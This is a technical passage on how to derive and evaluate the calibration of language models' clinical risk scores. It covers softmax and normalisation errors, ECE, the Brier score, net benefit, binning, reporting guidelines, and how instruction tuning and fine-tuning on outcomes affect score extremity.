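
exp(ln a) / (exp(ln a) + exp(ln b)) = a / (a + b).

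*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* uses this method: *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes exponentiating the log probabilities of the permitted tokens and dividing each by their sum. The mistake is to exponentiate the probabilities themselves. The result is then

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))),

the logistic function of the difference between two probabilities. That difference cannot be less than −1 or more than 1, so the score must lie between 0.27 and 0.73. A patient with 0.98 on "yes" and 0.01 on "no" should have a two-option score of 0.99 and gets 0.73 instead. Patients 1 and 2 get 0.52 and 0.48.

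Applying softmax to small probabilities almost removes the differences between them. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) shows that as the probabilities approach 0, each option's share approaches 1 divided by the number of options. For example, dividing probabilities of 0.020, 0.010 and 0.001 by their total gives 0.65, 0.32 and 0.03. Softmax gives 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, although the first option is 20 times as probable as the last.

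*STEER-ME* (2025), a test of models' reasoning in microeconomics, describes a rule that includes this step. The rule first mixes the options' probabilities with an even split, giving the even split more weight when the leftover probability is large, and then applies softmax to the mixture. Mixing is a reasonable way to discount answers that received little probability, but the softmax would cap any two-option score at 0.73, even for a model that put all its probability on one answer. For patient 1, the rule gives 0.51.

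The error is easy to miss in a study that reports only ranking measures such as AUROC. When a and b add up to 1, the faulty score rises whenever the correct one does, so the AUROC is the same. Yes/no scores that all lie between 0.27 and 0.73, or that barely differ, are a warning sign. Gao and colleagues obtained near-constant scores of about 0.33, which fit this pattern. But they describe applying softmax to logits, and applying it to two small probabilities would give scores near 0.5, so the cause remains unknown.

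*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* notes that plain division can be numerically unstable, since a computer may round extremely small probabilities to 0. Computing the score from the log probabilities, as 1 / (1 + exp(ln b − ln a)), avoids this because it needs only their difference.

### Why adding up to 1 is not enough

Dividing the yes and no probabilities, a and b, by their total makes them add up to 1, as it would any two positive numbers. The division doesn't use patient outcomes or the death rate at a particular hospital, so it can bring the scores closer to the observed frequencies only by luck. It also leaves the log-odds, ln(a/b), unchanged. If a model's log-odds for death are too high by 2 for every patient, they are still too high by 2 after normalising.

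*DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes screening system that reads a patient's risk from a softmax over two answer tokens, so its scores are normalised. The average score on the test patients was about 0.213, but only about 6% of them developed type 2 diabetes within a year, so the system overstated the average risk by a factor of about three and a half.

The answer words also make the score harder to read as a risk. In Liu and colleagues' study, a two-option score of 0.95 for HIGH means that the model would almost certainly call the woman's risk high, not that she has a 95% chance of diabetes. A doctor might reasonably call a five-year risk of 30% high. Without any instruction about the consequences of errors, Llama-3.1-8B answered HIGH for 88% of the women with diabetes and 51% of those without it, even though nearly all its probability was on the two permitted words.

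Normalising can move a score away from the true risk. Since a + b is less than 1, the two-option score is always higher than the raw score. Suppose a patient's true risk is 10% and the model gives "yes" 0.10 and "no" 0.40. The raw score is right, and the two-option score, 0.20, is twice the true risk. But the raw score is right only because the model put half its probability on words other than "yes" and "no". A stricter prompt that removed those words and left the ratio between the answers unchanged would raise the raw score to 0.20 as well. A researcher studying a rare outcome might miss this and conclude that raw scores are better calibrated.

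Wienholt and colleagues' results suggest that normalised scores can be far from frequencies. When asked whether each CheXpert X-ray was normal, MedGemma-27B answered "no" for every image, yet its scores ranked normal images above abnormal ones with an AUROC of 0.921. The researchers used separate images to choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of normal images identified) and specificity (the share of abnormal images rejected). At that threshold, 0.005, the model identified 94.5% of the normal images and rejected 69.6% of the others. For detecting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the threshold chosen this way was 0.899.

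If scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity equals the prevalence of the finding. Lowering the threshold past an image with probability t raises expected sensitivity in proportion to t / prevalence and lowers expected specificity in proportion to (1 − t) / (1 − prevalence), and the two balance when t equals the prevalence. If these scores were calibrated, about one X-ray in 200 would be normal and nine in ten would show a device. Neither looks likely. On the same images, the model's scores are far too low for normal X-rays and apparently too high for devices.

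## Checking whether the scores are calibrated

Researchers check calibration by comparing the scores with patients' known outcomes. They use several measures because scores can be wrong in several ways, and some measures miss errors that others catch. For example, a model might give each of 1,000 patients a score of either 0.30 or 0.90, and 100 of the patients might die.

| Score | Patients | Deaths | Observed frequency |
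|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 900 | 50 | 0.056 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

Pairing each of the 100 patients who died with each of the 900 who survived gives 90,000 pairs. The patient who died has the higher score in 42,500 of them, the same score in 45,000 and the lower score in 2,500. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 65,000 / 90,000, or 0.72. The model ranks patients moderately well, but both of its scores are far too high.

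### Average risk, intercept and slope

The simplest check compares the mean score with the share of patients who had the outcome. Here the mean score is (900 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.90) / 1,000 = 0.36, and the observed share is 0.10. The expected number of deaths is therefore 360, but only 100 patients died. Statisticians often report this comparison as the ratio of observed to expected events (the O:E ratio), which is 100 / 360 = 0.28. A ratio below 1 means that the scores are too high on average.

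The calibration intercept measures the same error on the log-odds scale. The researcher fits

ln(P(death) / (1 − P(death))) = a + log-odds of the score

to the patients' outcomes. The intercept, *a*, is the amount to add to every patient's log-odds so that the expected number of deaths equals the observed number. The ideal value is 0. In the example it is −2.06, which means that the odds of death implied by the scores are about eight times too high.

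The calibration slope needs a second number, *b*, which multiplies the log-odds:

ln(P(death) / (1 − P(death))) = c + b × log-odds of the score.

A slope of 1 means the scores are spread out by the right amount. If the slope is below 1, they are too extreme, and if it is above 1, they are too close together. In the example, the two scores are 3.04 apart in log-odds and the two observed frequencies are 2.83 apart, so the slope is 2.83 / 3.04 = 0.93. Nearly all of this model's error is a shift that affects everyone equally. A model whose scores are almost all close to 0 or 1, as happens when it reasons before answering, would probably have a slope far below 1.

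Neither number can be computed if any patient scores exactly 0 or 1, because the log-odds of those scores are infinite. This can happen when, for example, one of the answers is missing from the list of 20 tokens that an interface returns. Studies usually replace these scores with a value such as 0.001 or 0.999. They should report the value they used, because it can change the slope.

Van Calster and colleagues' guidance on performance measures describes four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. The O:E ratio and the intercept test the mean level, and an intercept of 0 with a slope of 1 satisfies the weak level. Moderate calibration requires the observed frequency to match the score at every value. Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics, which is hardly ever possible to check.

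### The calibration curve and the expected calibration error

The calibration curve tests moderate calibration by plotting the observed frequency, P(Y = 1 | score = p), against the score p. If the scores are calibrated, the curve lies on the diagonal. The example has only two points, (0.30, 0.056) and (0.90, 0.50), and both are well below the diagonal because the scores are too high. Real models usually give many different scores, and few patients share any one of them, so the researcher must pool patients with similar scores by sorting them into bins or fitting a smooth curve to the outcomes.

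The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the binned curve to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of patients in the bin) × |observed frequency in the bin − mean score in the bin|.

In the example this is 0.9 × |0.056 − 0.30| + 0.1 × |0.50 − 0.90| = 0.22 + 0.04 = 0.26, so the scores differ from the observed frequencies by 26 percentage points on average.

The ECE is at least as large as the difference between the mean score and the prevalence, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the means but not in the ECE. In the example the two are equal because both scores are too high. Readers can therefore calculate a minimum ECE for studies that report only averages. In Lee and colleagues' test of MedJev, the mean score for death in hospital was 0.312 and 2.6% of patients died, so the ECE was at least 0.28 for any choice of bins.

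Many papers on language models use "ECE" for a different quantity, the top-label ECE, which compares the model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right. A low top-label ECE does not guarantee calibrated risks. Suppose 100 patients score 0.30 and 10 of them die, while another 100 score 0.70 and 50 die. Both scores are 0.20 higher than the observed death rates, so the ECE of the risk scores is 0.20. The model predicts survival for the first group and death for the second, each with a confidence of 0.70. It is right for 90 + 50 = 140 of the 200 patients, or 70%, so its top-label ECE is 0.

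### When the score is the same for everyone

A score can have a low ECE even if it doesn't depend on the patient. In the 1,000-patient example, assigning every patient a score of 0.10, the prevalence, would give an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

Gao and colleagues' study of sepsis, abnormal heart rhythm and heart failure shows how this affects published figures. Physicians had established the 660 patients' diagnoses by reviewing their charts. The study compared four ways of getting a probability. Two used only the language model, either reading the scores from the answer letters or asking "How likely is it" and taking the percentage the model wrote. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and trained it on the patients' diagnoses. Its input was either the original measurements or the language model's internal state after reading them.

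The scores read from the answer letters were all close to 0.33, and their mean AUROC was 0.499 (95% confidence interval 0.478 to 0.519). Because the patients all have nearly the same score, they fall into one bin, and the ECE is the distance between 0.33 and the prevalence. The first row of the table gives that distance, and the other rows give the reported ECEs.

| | Sepsis (43%) | Abnormal rhythm (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
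|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of 0.33 from prevalence | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Answer letters, Mistral-7B | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Answer letters, Llama 3 70B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Written percentage, Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Written percentage, Llama 3 70B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost on internal state, Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| XGBoost on internal state, Llama 3 70B | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
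| XGBoost on measurements | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The match is only rough. With the stated prevalence, the ECE for sepsis could not have been below 0.09, but the reported value is 0.07, and the paper does not describe how the ECE was computed. Even so, the scores look well calibrated for sepsis and poorly calibrated for heart failure because the mean score, about 33%, is closer to the prevalence of sepsis (43%) than to that of heart failure (11%). Neither model was any better at recognising sepsis than heart failure. In a hospital where 10% of patients had sepsis, the same scores would have an ECE of about 0.23.

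The answer letters had the best ECE for sepsis, ahead of XGBoost trained on the patients' measurements. But XGBoost on Mistral's internal state had an AUROC of 0.711, and the researchers report that XGBoost on the measurements did about as well. A hospital that chose by ECE alone would have picked the answer letters, even though they could not tell one patient from another.

A low ECE can also be misleading for the written percentages. Llama's ECE for heart failure was 0.77, which at a prevalence of 11% means its average written risk was at least 66%. When the prompt also gave the patient's sex, the ECE fell to 0.01. But the mean AUROC of the written percentages was only 0.509, so the model had probably switched to giving nearly everyone a figure close to 11%, and is unlikely to have learned to recognise heart failure.

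The paper does not explain why the answer-letter scores fall in a narrow range. Applying softmax to the probabilities of three options could produce values near one third, but the paper describes only two options.

### The Brier score and a constant baseline

The Brier score penalises a constant score for failing to separate patients. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

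Brier = (1/n) × sum over patients of (score − outcome)², with the outcome coded 1 or 0.

In the 1,000-patient example, a death at a score of 0.30 adds 0.49 to the sum of squared errors and a survivor adds 0.09. At a score of 0.90, a death adds 0.01 and a survivor adds 0.81. The total is 50 × 0.49 + 850 × 0.09 + 50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81 = 142, which makes the Brier score 0.142. By this measure, the model does worse than giving every patient the overall death rate of 0.10, which would score 0.090.

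The Brier score is the sum of two parts. In the example, 0.070 of the 0.142 comes from miscalibration, the squared distance between each score and its observed frequency. The other 0.072 is the uncertainty that would remain if each group had the right score. Because 0.072 is lower than 0.090, the model's ranking contains useful information, but miscalibration raises the total above 0.090.

Van Calster and colleagues call a measure proper if the correct probabilities get the best expected value, and strictly proper if only they do. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the ECE is not, because giving every patient a score equal to the prevalence also results in an ECE of 0.

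A study of medical triage shows how misleading the ECE can be without a baseline. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision model Jev and four general language models on written cases from a public benchmark. At each point in a case, the model had to divide its probability among four actions: asking for more information, advising self-care, recommending non-urgent care or sending the patient to urgent care. Jev returned the probabilities directly, and the others wrote them in their replies. The study also tested a baseline that ignored the case details and always gave each action its share of a separate set of 609 decision points. The baseline therefore always chose non-urgent care, with a confidence of 222 / 609 = 0.365. That was the right action at 35.6% of the test points, so its top-label ECE was 0.009.

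| | Accuracy | Top-label ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 53.3% | 0.226 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 57.0% | 0.133 | 0.630 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 0.241 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.6% | 0.203 | 0.667 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 0.317 | 0.793 |
| Fixed shares, case not read | 35.6% | 0.009 | 0.730 |

The baseline has by far the lowest ECE, yet it sends no one to urgent care. Its Brier score is worse than that of every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all four actions, so an even split scores 0.75. The test set had only 135 decision points from 62 cases, and the correct answers were the benchmark's reference labels, so the study provides little evidence about how patients would have fared.

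The baseline was harder to beat on the yes/no question of whether a patient had to supply more information before anyone could recommend care. Always predicting the fixed share of 0.269 gave a Brier score of 0.199. Jev scored 0.203 when the researchers took the probability from the four-way question and 0.212 when they asked separately whether the information was sufficient. These differences were well within the margin of error, so the study gives no evidence that Jev's probabilities were better than a fixed number for this question, although a Brier score of about 0.2 would have looked respectable without the baseline.

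### Net benefit at a treatment threshold

None of these measures takes account of the decision that the score is meant to support. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to conclude that a model should be used, because neither considers the harms of the two kinds of error. Net benefit does. It counts the patients treated correctly and subtracts those treated needlessly, weighted by the exchange rate implied by the threshold *t*:

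net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

At a threshold of 10%, the weight is 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9, so nine needless treatments offset the benefit of one correct treatment. In the example, both scores are above 0.10, so the doctor treats all 1,000 patients, 100 correctly and 900 needlessly. The net benefit is 0.100 − 0.900 / 9 = 0, the same as treating nobody, so the model is of no use at this threshold.

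A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside two strategies that need no model, treating everyone and treating nobody. The table gives four points on the curve, along with the net benefit of treating only the 100 patients with the higher score.

| Threshold | The model's scores | Treat everyone | Treat only the 100 scored 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.047 |
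| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |
| 20% | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.038 |
| 40% | 0.017 | −0.500 | 0.017 |

At thresholds up to 30%, a doctor who follows the model's scores treats everyone, which does more harm than good at 20%. At 10% and 20%, it would be better to treat only the higher-scoring group, as a doctor who knew the correct risks of 0.056 and 0.50 would do. The scores rank the two groups correctly, but a doctor who compares the raw scores with the threshold cannot use that ranking. Between 30% and 50%, the miscalibration does no harm because both scores fall on the correct side of the threshold. Between 50% and 90%, it does harm again because the doctor still treats the higher-scoring group, although its true risk is only 0.50. At a threshold of 60%, for example, the net benefit is −0.025, which is worse than treating nobody.

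Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by choosing the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this for clinical decisions because it treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

### Choosing the bins

The ECE depends on how patients are binned. Cruz and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, a common choice, and also reported a version with equal numbers of patients in each bin. The two can differ a lot when an outcome is rare. Suppose a model gives half its patients a score of 0.02 and the other half 0.06, and 4% of each half die. Every score is off by 0.02, and a doctor with a 5% treatment threshold would treat half the patients even though their risk is only 4%. With ten equal-width bins, all the patients fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1, where the mean score and the observed frequency are both 0.04, so the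 ECE is 0. Two bins with equal numbers of patients would give 0.02, the true value. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that binning can hide opposite errors within a bin.

Narrower bins reveal such errors but contain fewer patients, so their observed frequencies vary more by chance. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of models that classify clinical conditions, describes this trade-off and notes that the noise is worst for low-prevalence conditions. Its overall ECEs changed moderately with the number of bins. In the triage study, however, Jev's ECE for the action of asking for more information was 0.185 with 5, 10 and 15 bins. The number of bins makes no difference when all the errors run in the same direction, and Jev chose this action far too rarely. Reporting the ECE with several numbers of bins is a good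 idea and takes almost no extra work.

### Small samples and rare outcomes

Even perfect scores have an ECE above 0 in a finite sample. If 100 patients each have a true risk of 0.10 and a score of 0.10, the number who die will often be 8 or 13 instead of 10, and the ECE counts every such difference as an error. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for the integrated calibration index, which is the ECE with a smooth curve in place of bins. If the curve's true error at some score is 0 and its standard error is σ, the measured absolute error will average σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

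For the 100 patients, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, so the average measured error is about 0.024. With 10,000 patients it would be 0.0024. Using more bins increases the measured error because each bin contains fewer patients. One thousand patients with correct scores of about 0.10 would have an average ECE of 0.008 in a single bin and 0.024 in ten equal bins.

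The bias shrinks as the true error grows. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a true error of 0.010 is measured as 0.025 on average, and a true error of 0.045 as 0.047. An ECE of 0.26 is therefore hardly affected, but a comparison between two models with ECEs of 0.02 and 0.03 on a few hundred patients may be meaningless. Of the corrections that Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested, the one that removed the most bias shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor, chosen so that the shrunken curve plus chance would produce the measured error. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a correction on some patients and measures how much it improves the scores of others. Chance then tends to make the estimate too low instead of too high.

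When an outcome is rare, the number of events limits what a researcher can learn, even from a large sample. Rare outcomes also make some figures look better than they are. If 2.6% of patients die, giving everyone a score of 0.026 has a Brier score of 0.025, so a model with a Brier score of 0.03 does worse than giving everyone the same score. Some researchers advise replacing the AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve when outcomes are rare. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the AUROC still measures ranking correctly, and that the alternative depends on prevalence and ignores patients who were correctly left untreated.

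Building a test set with equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome does more damage. Suppose a researcher keeps all 100 deaths from the 1,000-patient example and draws 100 of the 900 survivors at random. About 94 of those survivors will have a score of 0.30 and 6 will have 0.90. The observed frequency of death is then about 0.35 for patients scored 0.30 and 0.90 for those scored 0.90. The ECE falls from 0.26 to about 0.03, while the AUROC stays at 0.72. The model would look nearly ready for use, but only because its scores happen to be close to the observed frequencies when half the patients die.

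### Confidence intervals and patient groups

Confidence intervals show which gaps are larger than chance would produce. In the example, 50 deaths among 900 patients give an observed frequency of 0.056, with a 95% interval of 0.041 to 0.071, well below 0.30. Among the 100 patients scored 0.90, the interval is 0.40 to 0.60.

The usual way to get a confidence interval for measures such as the ECE and the Brier score is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test patients, with replacement, and recomputes the measure on each. If some patients have several records, whole patients should be drawn, because treating similar records as independent makes the interval too narrow. You et al. similarly kept all the decision points of a case together. They also warn about bins with few cases. If a bin contains three patients and all survive, every resample gives a frequency of 0, so the interval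 has no width even though three patients are too few to estimate the risk precisely.

Scores that are calibrated overall can still be wrong for particular groups, as a single score of 0.16 would be for the breast and pancreatic cancer patients in Zhan and colleagues' data. Cruz and colleagues write the stricter condition as

P(Y = 1 | group = g, score = r) = r for every group g and every score r.

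Even if the scores are correct for every patient, the measured calibration error will on average be ten times as large in a minority group of 100 patients as in a majority group of 10,000. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that this difference in sample size alone can make a model appear unfair to an under-represented group. It is also a mistake to dismiss a real difference as noise because the group's interval is wide. Comparing the mean score with the observed frequency in each group is a sensible first step because it needs fewer patients than a full calibration curve.

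### What reporting and appraisal guidelines ask for

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and recommended four assessments as essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the scores for patients with and without the outcome. The last plot would immediately show near-constant scores like those in Gao and colleagues' study.

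Three guidelines apply to studies of language-model risk scores. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out what any study of a clinical prediction model should report. The checklist asks for:

- all the measures and plots used to evaluate performance, with calibration, discrimination and clinical utility as the examples;
- how the predictions were calculated, including the formula, code or interface;
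- performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key patient groups;
- any recalibration, and the performance afterwards.

The checklist's glossary says that calibration is best assessed with a smooth curve fitted to individual patients' data. The checklist covers only reporting, so a study can follow it fully and still show that its scores are poor.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased. They cover whether the sample size was reasonable, whether data leakage was avoided, and whether performance was evaluated appropriately, again with calibration, discrimination and net benefit as examples. They also cover whether researchers who corrected for a rare outcome evaluated the model on data without that correction. An evaluation on the balanced test set above would fail this last check.

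*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to language models, and its checklist is the most specific about how the number was obtained. It covers the model's name and version, the prompt, the settings, the form of the output before and after processing, how any probabilities were determined and how thresholds were chosen. However, none of its items mentions calibration, and researchers choose their own performance measures. A study could complete the checklist and report only accuracy, so anyone offering the output as a patient's risk should follow TRIPOD+AI as well. A panel reviews TRIPOD-LLM every three months, so the current version may differ from the published one.

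None of the three checklists includes a comparison with a constant score equal to the prevalence. Researchers can add this comparison to any results table without running the model again.

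## How training pushes scores towards 0 and 1

Two language models can rank the same patients equally well but give them very different scores because their training differed. A base model is trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning makes it an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies and on people's preferences between replies. When an outcome is uncertain, a base model's two-option scores tend to cluster near 0.5, while an instruction-tuned model's tend to cluster near 0 or 1.

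### What each kind of training rewards

Very little of a base model's training text pairs a patient's record with a question about the future and its correct answer, so the model has had few chances to learn to predict the answer word from a record. If it cannot tell whether A or B comes next, it minimises its loss by giving them about equal probability. This is a likely but unproven explanation for scores near 0.5.

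Base models can also look underconfident because they don't follow the answer format. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) gave Llama models multiple-choice questions and found that the base versions seldom began a reply with an answer letter, so the letters' raw probabilities were low. With five worked examples in the prompt, the models learned the format and their calibration improved. Dividing by the two options' total probability removes this effect from a two-option score, so it cannot explain why those scores cluster near 0.5.

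Instruction tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the base model's loss but replaces ordinary text with prompts and good replies. Suppose a share *q* of the examples of some kind have the answer "yes", and the model gives "yes" the score *s*. Its average loss on them is

−q × ln(s) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − s),

which is lowest when s = q. If one in five similar patients dies, the best score is 0.2. But when a question has one right answer, as in the anaphylactic shock example, q is 1 for that answer and the loss keeps falling as s approaches 1. A model that trains mainly on such questions learns to turn evidence into near certainty. It sees few examples in which the same description leads to "yes" for some people and "no" for others, and only those would teach it to answer 0.2.

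The next stage rewards whole replies. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model answers "yes" with probability s for a patient whose risk is 20%. The expected reward is

0.2 × s + 0.8 × (1 − s) = 0.8 − 0.6 × s,

which is highest at s = 0. This reward would push scores to the extremes even if every training question concerned an uncertain outcome. Real rewards come from people's preferences and are less simple, but they too judge the reply that the model wrote, not the probability it gave to the alternative.

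He and colleagues followed two models through these stages using exam questions. Llama 7B became more confident at every stage. Mistral 7B's confidence did not change during supervised fine-tuning but rose sharply during preference training. Confidence rose whether or not accuracy did. Of the tuned models, only the supervised-only version of Mistral kept its base model's calibration, so in that case preference training caused the miscalibration.

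### The census experiment

Cruz and colleagues isolated the effect of instruction tuning on uncertain outcomes. They tested 17 models: eight open models, each in base and tuned versions, and GPT-4o mini. The main task was to predict whether a working American earned more than $50,000 a year from ten facts, such as age, schooling, occupation and weekly hours. The test set had 160,000 people from the 2018 census survey, 37% of whom earned more than that. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and income is not a medical outcome, though it is uncertain, as patients' outcomes are.

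The table shows results for two of the largest pairs and for XGBoost trained on 1.5 million other people. The last row follows from the 37% prevalence.

| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 68% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 76% |
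| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 82% |
| 0.37 for everyone | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 63% |

Tuning left the AUROCs unchanged and raised the calibration error of both models. The tuned Llama had a worse Brier score than a constant prediction, even though it ranked people well.

To tell overconfidence from underconfidence, Cruz and colleagues subtracted the share of correct answers from the model's average confidence in its answers. The base Llama was underconfident by 0.07 and the tuned one was overconfident by 0.22. Given the two models' accuracies, the average confidence must have been about 0.63 before tuning and 0.91 after.

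In another test, the researchers gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, then added two facts at a time up to all ten. The first two facts predict income poorly, so calibrated scores should start close to 0.37 and spread out as facts are added. Both the base and tuned versions became more confident with more facts, but the standard deviation of the base model's scores stayed between 0.02 and 0.06, while the tuned model's was between 0.16 and 0.41. The variance of calibrated scores equals prevalence × (1 − prevalence) minus the Brier score, which makes XGBoost's standard deviation about 0.32 with all ten facts. The base model's scores were therefore much too close together by then.

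Tuning pushed scores towards 0 and 1 more consistently than it raised the ECE. Scores became more spread out in all eight pairs, though only slightly for Yi 34B. Across five census outcomes, tuning raised the ECE in 29 of 40 comparisons. For Llama 3 70B, it lowered the ECE on three of the five outcomes, including employment, where the ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.17. Scores near 0.5 can also be badly wrong. Most tuned models were better calibrated when they wrote a percentage than when their scores came from token probabilities.

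A tuned model's scores can be shifted in one direction as well as overconfident. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, read token probabilities from four tuned models on 31 datasets, some of them medical. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Overconfident scores give a calibration curve that crosses the diagonal, because the high scores are too high and the low ones too low. Many of their curves instead lay entirely on one side of the diagonal, so a model's scores for a given outcome were all too high or all too low.

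### Newer models and patient data

There is less evidence from patients, partly because most studies of clinical language models focus on discrimination and pay little attention to calibration (*CURA*, 2026). *ViSTA* is an exception. It measured the calibration of two-option scores before and after training on patients' outcomes, using Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and intensive care patients from a Boston hospital. The models were given charts of eleven measurements from the first 24 hours and answered 0 or 1 to whether the patient would develop acute kidney injury in the next 24 hours, or die before leaving hospital. The test set for kidney injury had 1,000 patients, of whom 20.5% developed it, and the test set for death had 1,000 patients, of whom 10.9% died.

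| Outcome | Model size | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 2 billion | 0.197 | 0.047 | 0.203 | 0.146 |
| Kidney injury | 4 billion | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.159 | 0.140 |
| Kidney injury | 9 billion | 0.242 | 0.082 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Death | 2 billion | 0.496 | 0.033 | 0.348 | 0.094 |
| Death | 4 billion | 0.386 | 0.038 | 0.254 | 0.091 |
| Death | 9 billion | 0.726 | 0.067 | 0.626 | 0.092 |

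Predicting the prevalence for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.163 for kidney injury and 0.097 for death. Before training, only the 4-billion-parameter model's kidney scores did better than this, and only slightly. The largest model's ECE of 0.726 for death means that its average score was at least 0.62, although only about one patient in nine died. Such scores are far too high overall, as were those of Lee and colleagues' MedJev for death in hospital, but they are not necessarily close to 0 or 1.

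Other studies of patients do show extreme scores. Bigan and Dufour's scores from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were mostly close to 0 or 1, and the best cut-offs for Qwen3-8B in Zhan and colleagues' cancer study were 0.998 or higher. But newer tuned models do not always give extreme scores. In *TRIAGE*, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B gave graded scores when they answered without reasoning. None of these studies compared a base model with its tuned version on the same patients, so the evidence that tuning causes extreme scores still comes mainly from census data and exam questions.

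### Training on patients' outcomes

Fine-tuning on patients with known outcomes uses the same loss as supervised instruction tuning, but with examples that instruction tuning lacks. If 20 of 100 similar patients die, the average loss is 0.50 at a score of 0.2, 0.64 at 0.05 and 0.69 at 0.5, so training moves the score towards 0.2. The loss also falls as the probability of tokens other than "yes" and "no" shrinks. At the minimum, "yes" has a probability of 0.2, "no" has 0.8 and all other tokens have 0, so the raw and two-option scores agree. *TRIAGE* notes that a percentage written by the model has no comparable target, because the data record only whether each patient died. Using 0% or 100% as the correct percentage would teach the model to write extreme percentages.

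*ViSTA* left the language model unchanged and trained a small adapter, a separate network that adds the exact measurements to the model's representation of the charts. Training used 5,000 examples for each outcome and the loss on the answer token. The ECE for death fell below 0.07 at every model size, with no later correction. Ranking also improved, with the 4-billion-parameter model's AUROC for death rising from 0.587 to 0.735. But better ranking alone cannot remove an average overshoot of 0.5 or more, so most of the gain in calibration must have come from training on the outcomes.

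The 4-billion model's ECE for kidney injury rose from 0.038 to 0.044, probably by chance. Even perfectly calibrated scores of about 0.2 would give an average ECE of about 0.03 for 1,000 patients split evenly into ten bins. The same model's Brier score improved from 0.159 to 0.140.

For death, the trained models' Brier scores were 0.091 to 0.094, only slightly better than the 0.097 from giving every patient the same score. Training on outcomes corrected the scale of the risk scores, but the models still could not predict with much confidence which patients would die.

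Fine-tuning can also make calibration worse. According to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), adapting a model to a specialised field often has this effect, usually by making the model overconfident. The best score for a group of similar patients is their death rate, but a likely reason for the overconfidence is that a large model can learn to tell every training patient apart and memorise whether each one died. Pushing their scores to 0 or 1 then lowers the training loss, as it does for questions with settled answers. *ViSTA* limited this risk by training fewer than a million parameters and stopping early based on results from separate patients.

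### Training samples with too many positive cases

When an outcome is rare, researchers often train on a sample with more positive cases than the population has. They duplicate patients with the outcome, discard some without it, or count errors on positive cases more heavily. The loss then has its minimum at the frequency in the altered sample. If the true prevalence is π and the training share is π′, a model that learns perfectly from the sample multiplies every patient's odds by

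[π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

If the true death rate is 13.2% and the training set has equal numbers of deaths and survivors, the predicted odds of death are multiplied by 6.6. A patient whose risk is 5% gets a score of 0.26, and one whose risk is 30% gets 0.74. The AUROC does not change.

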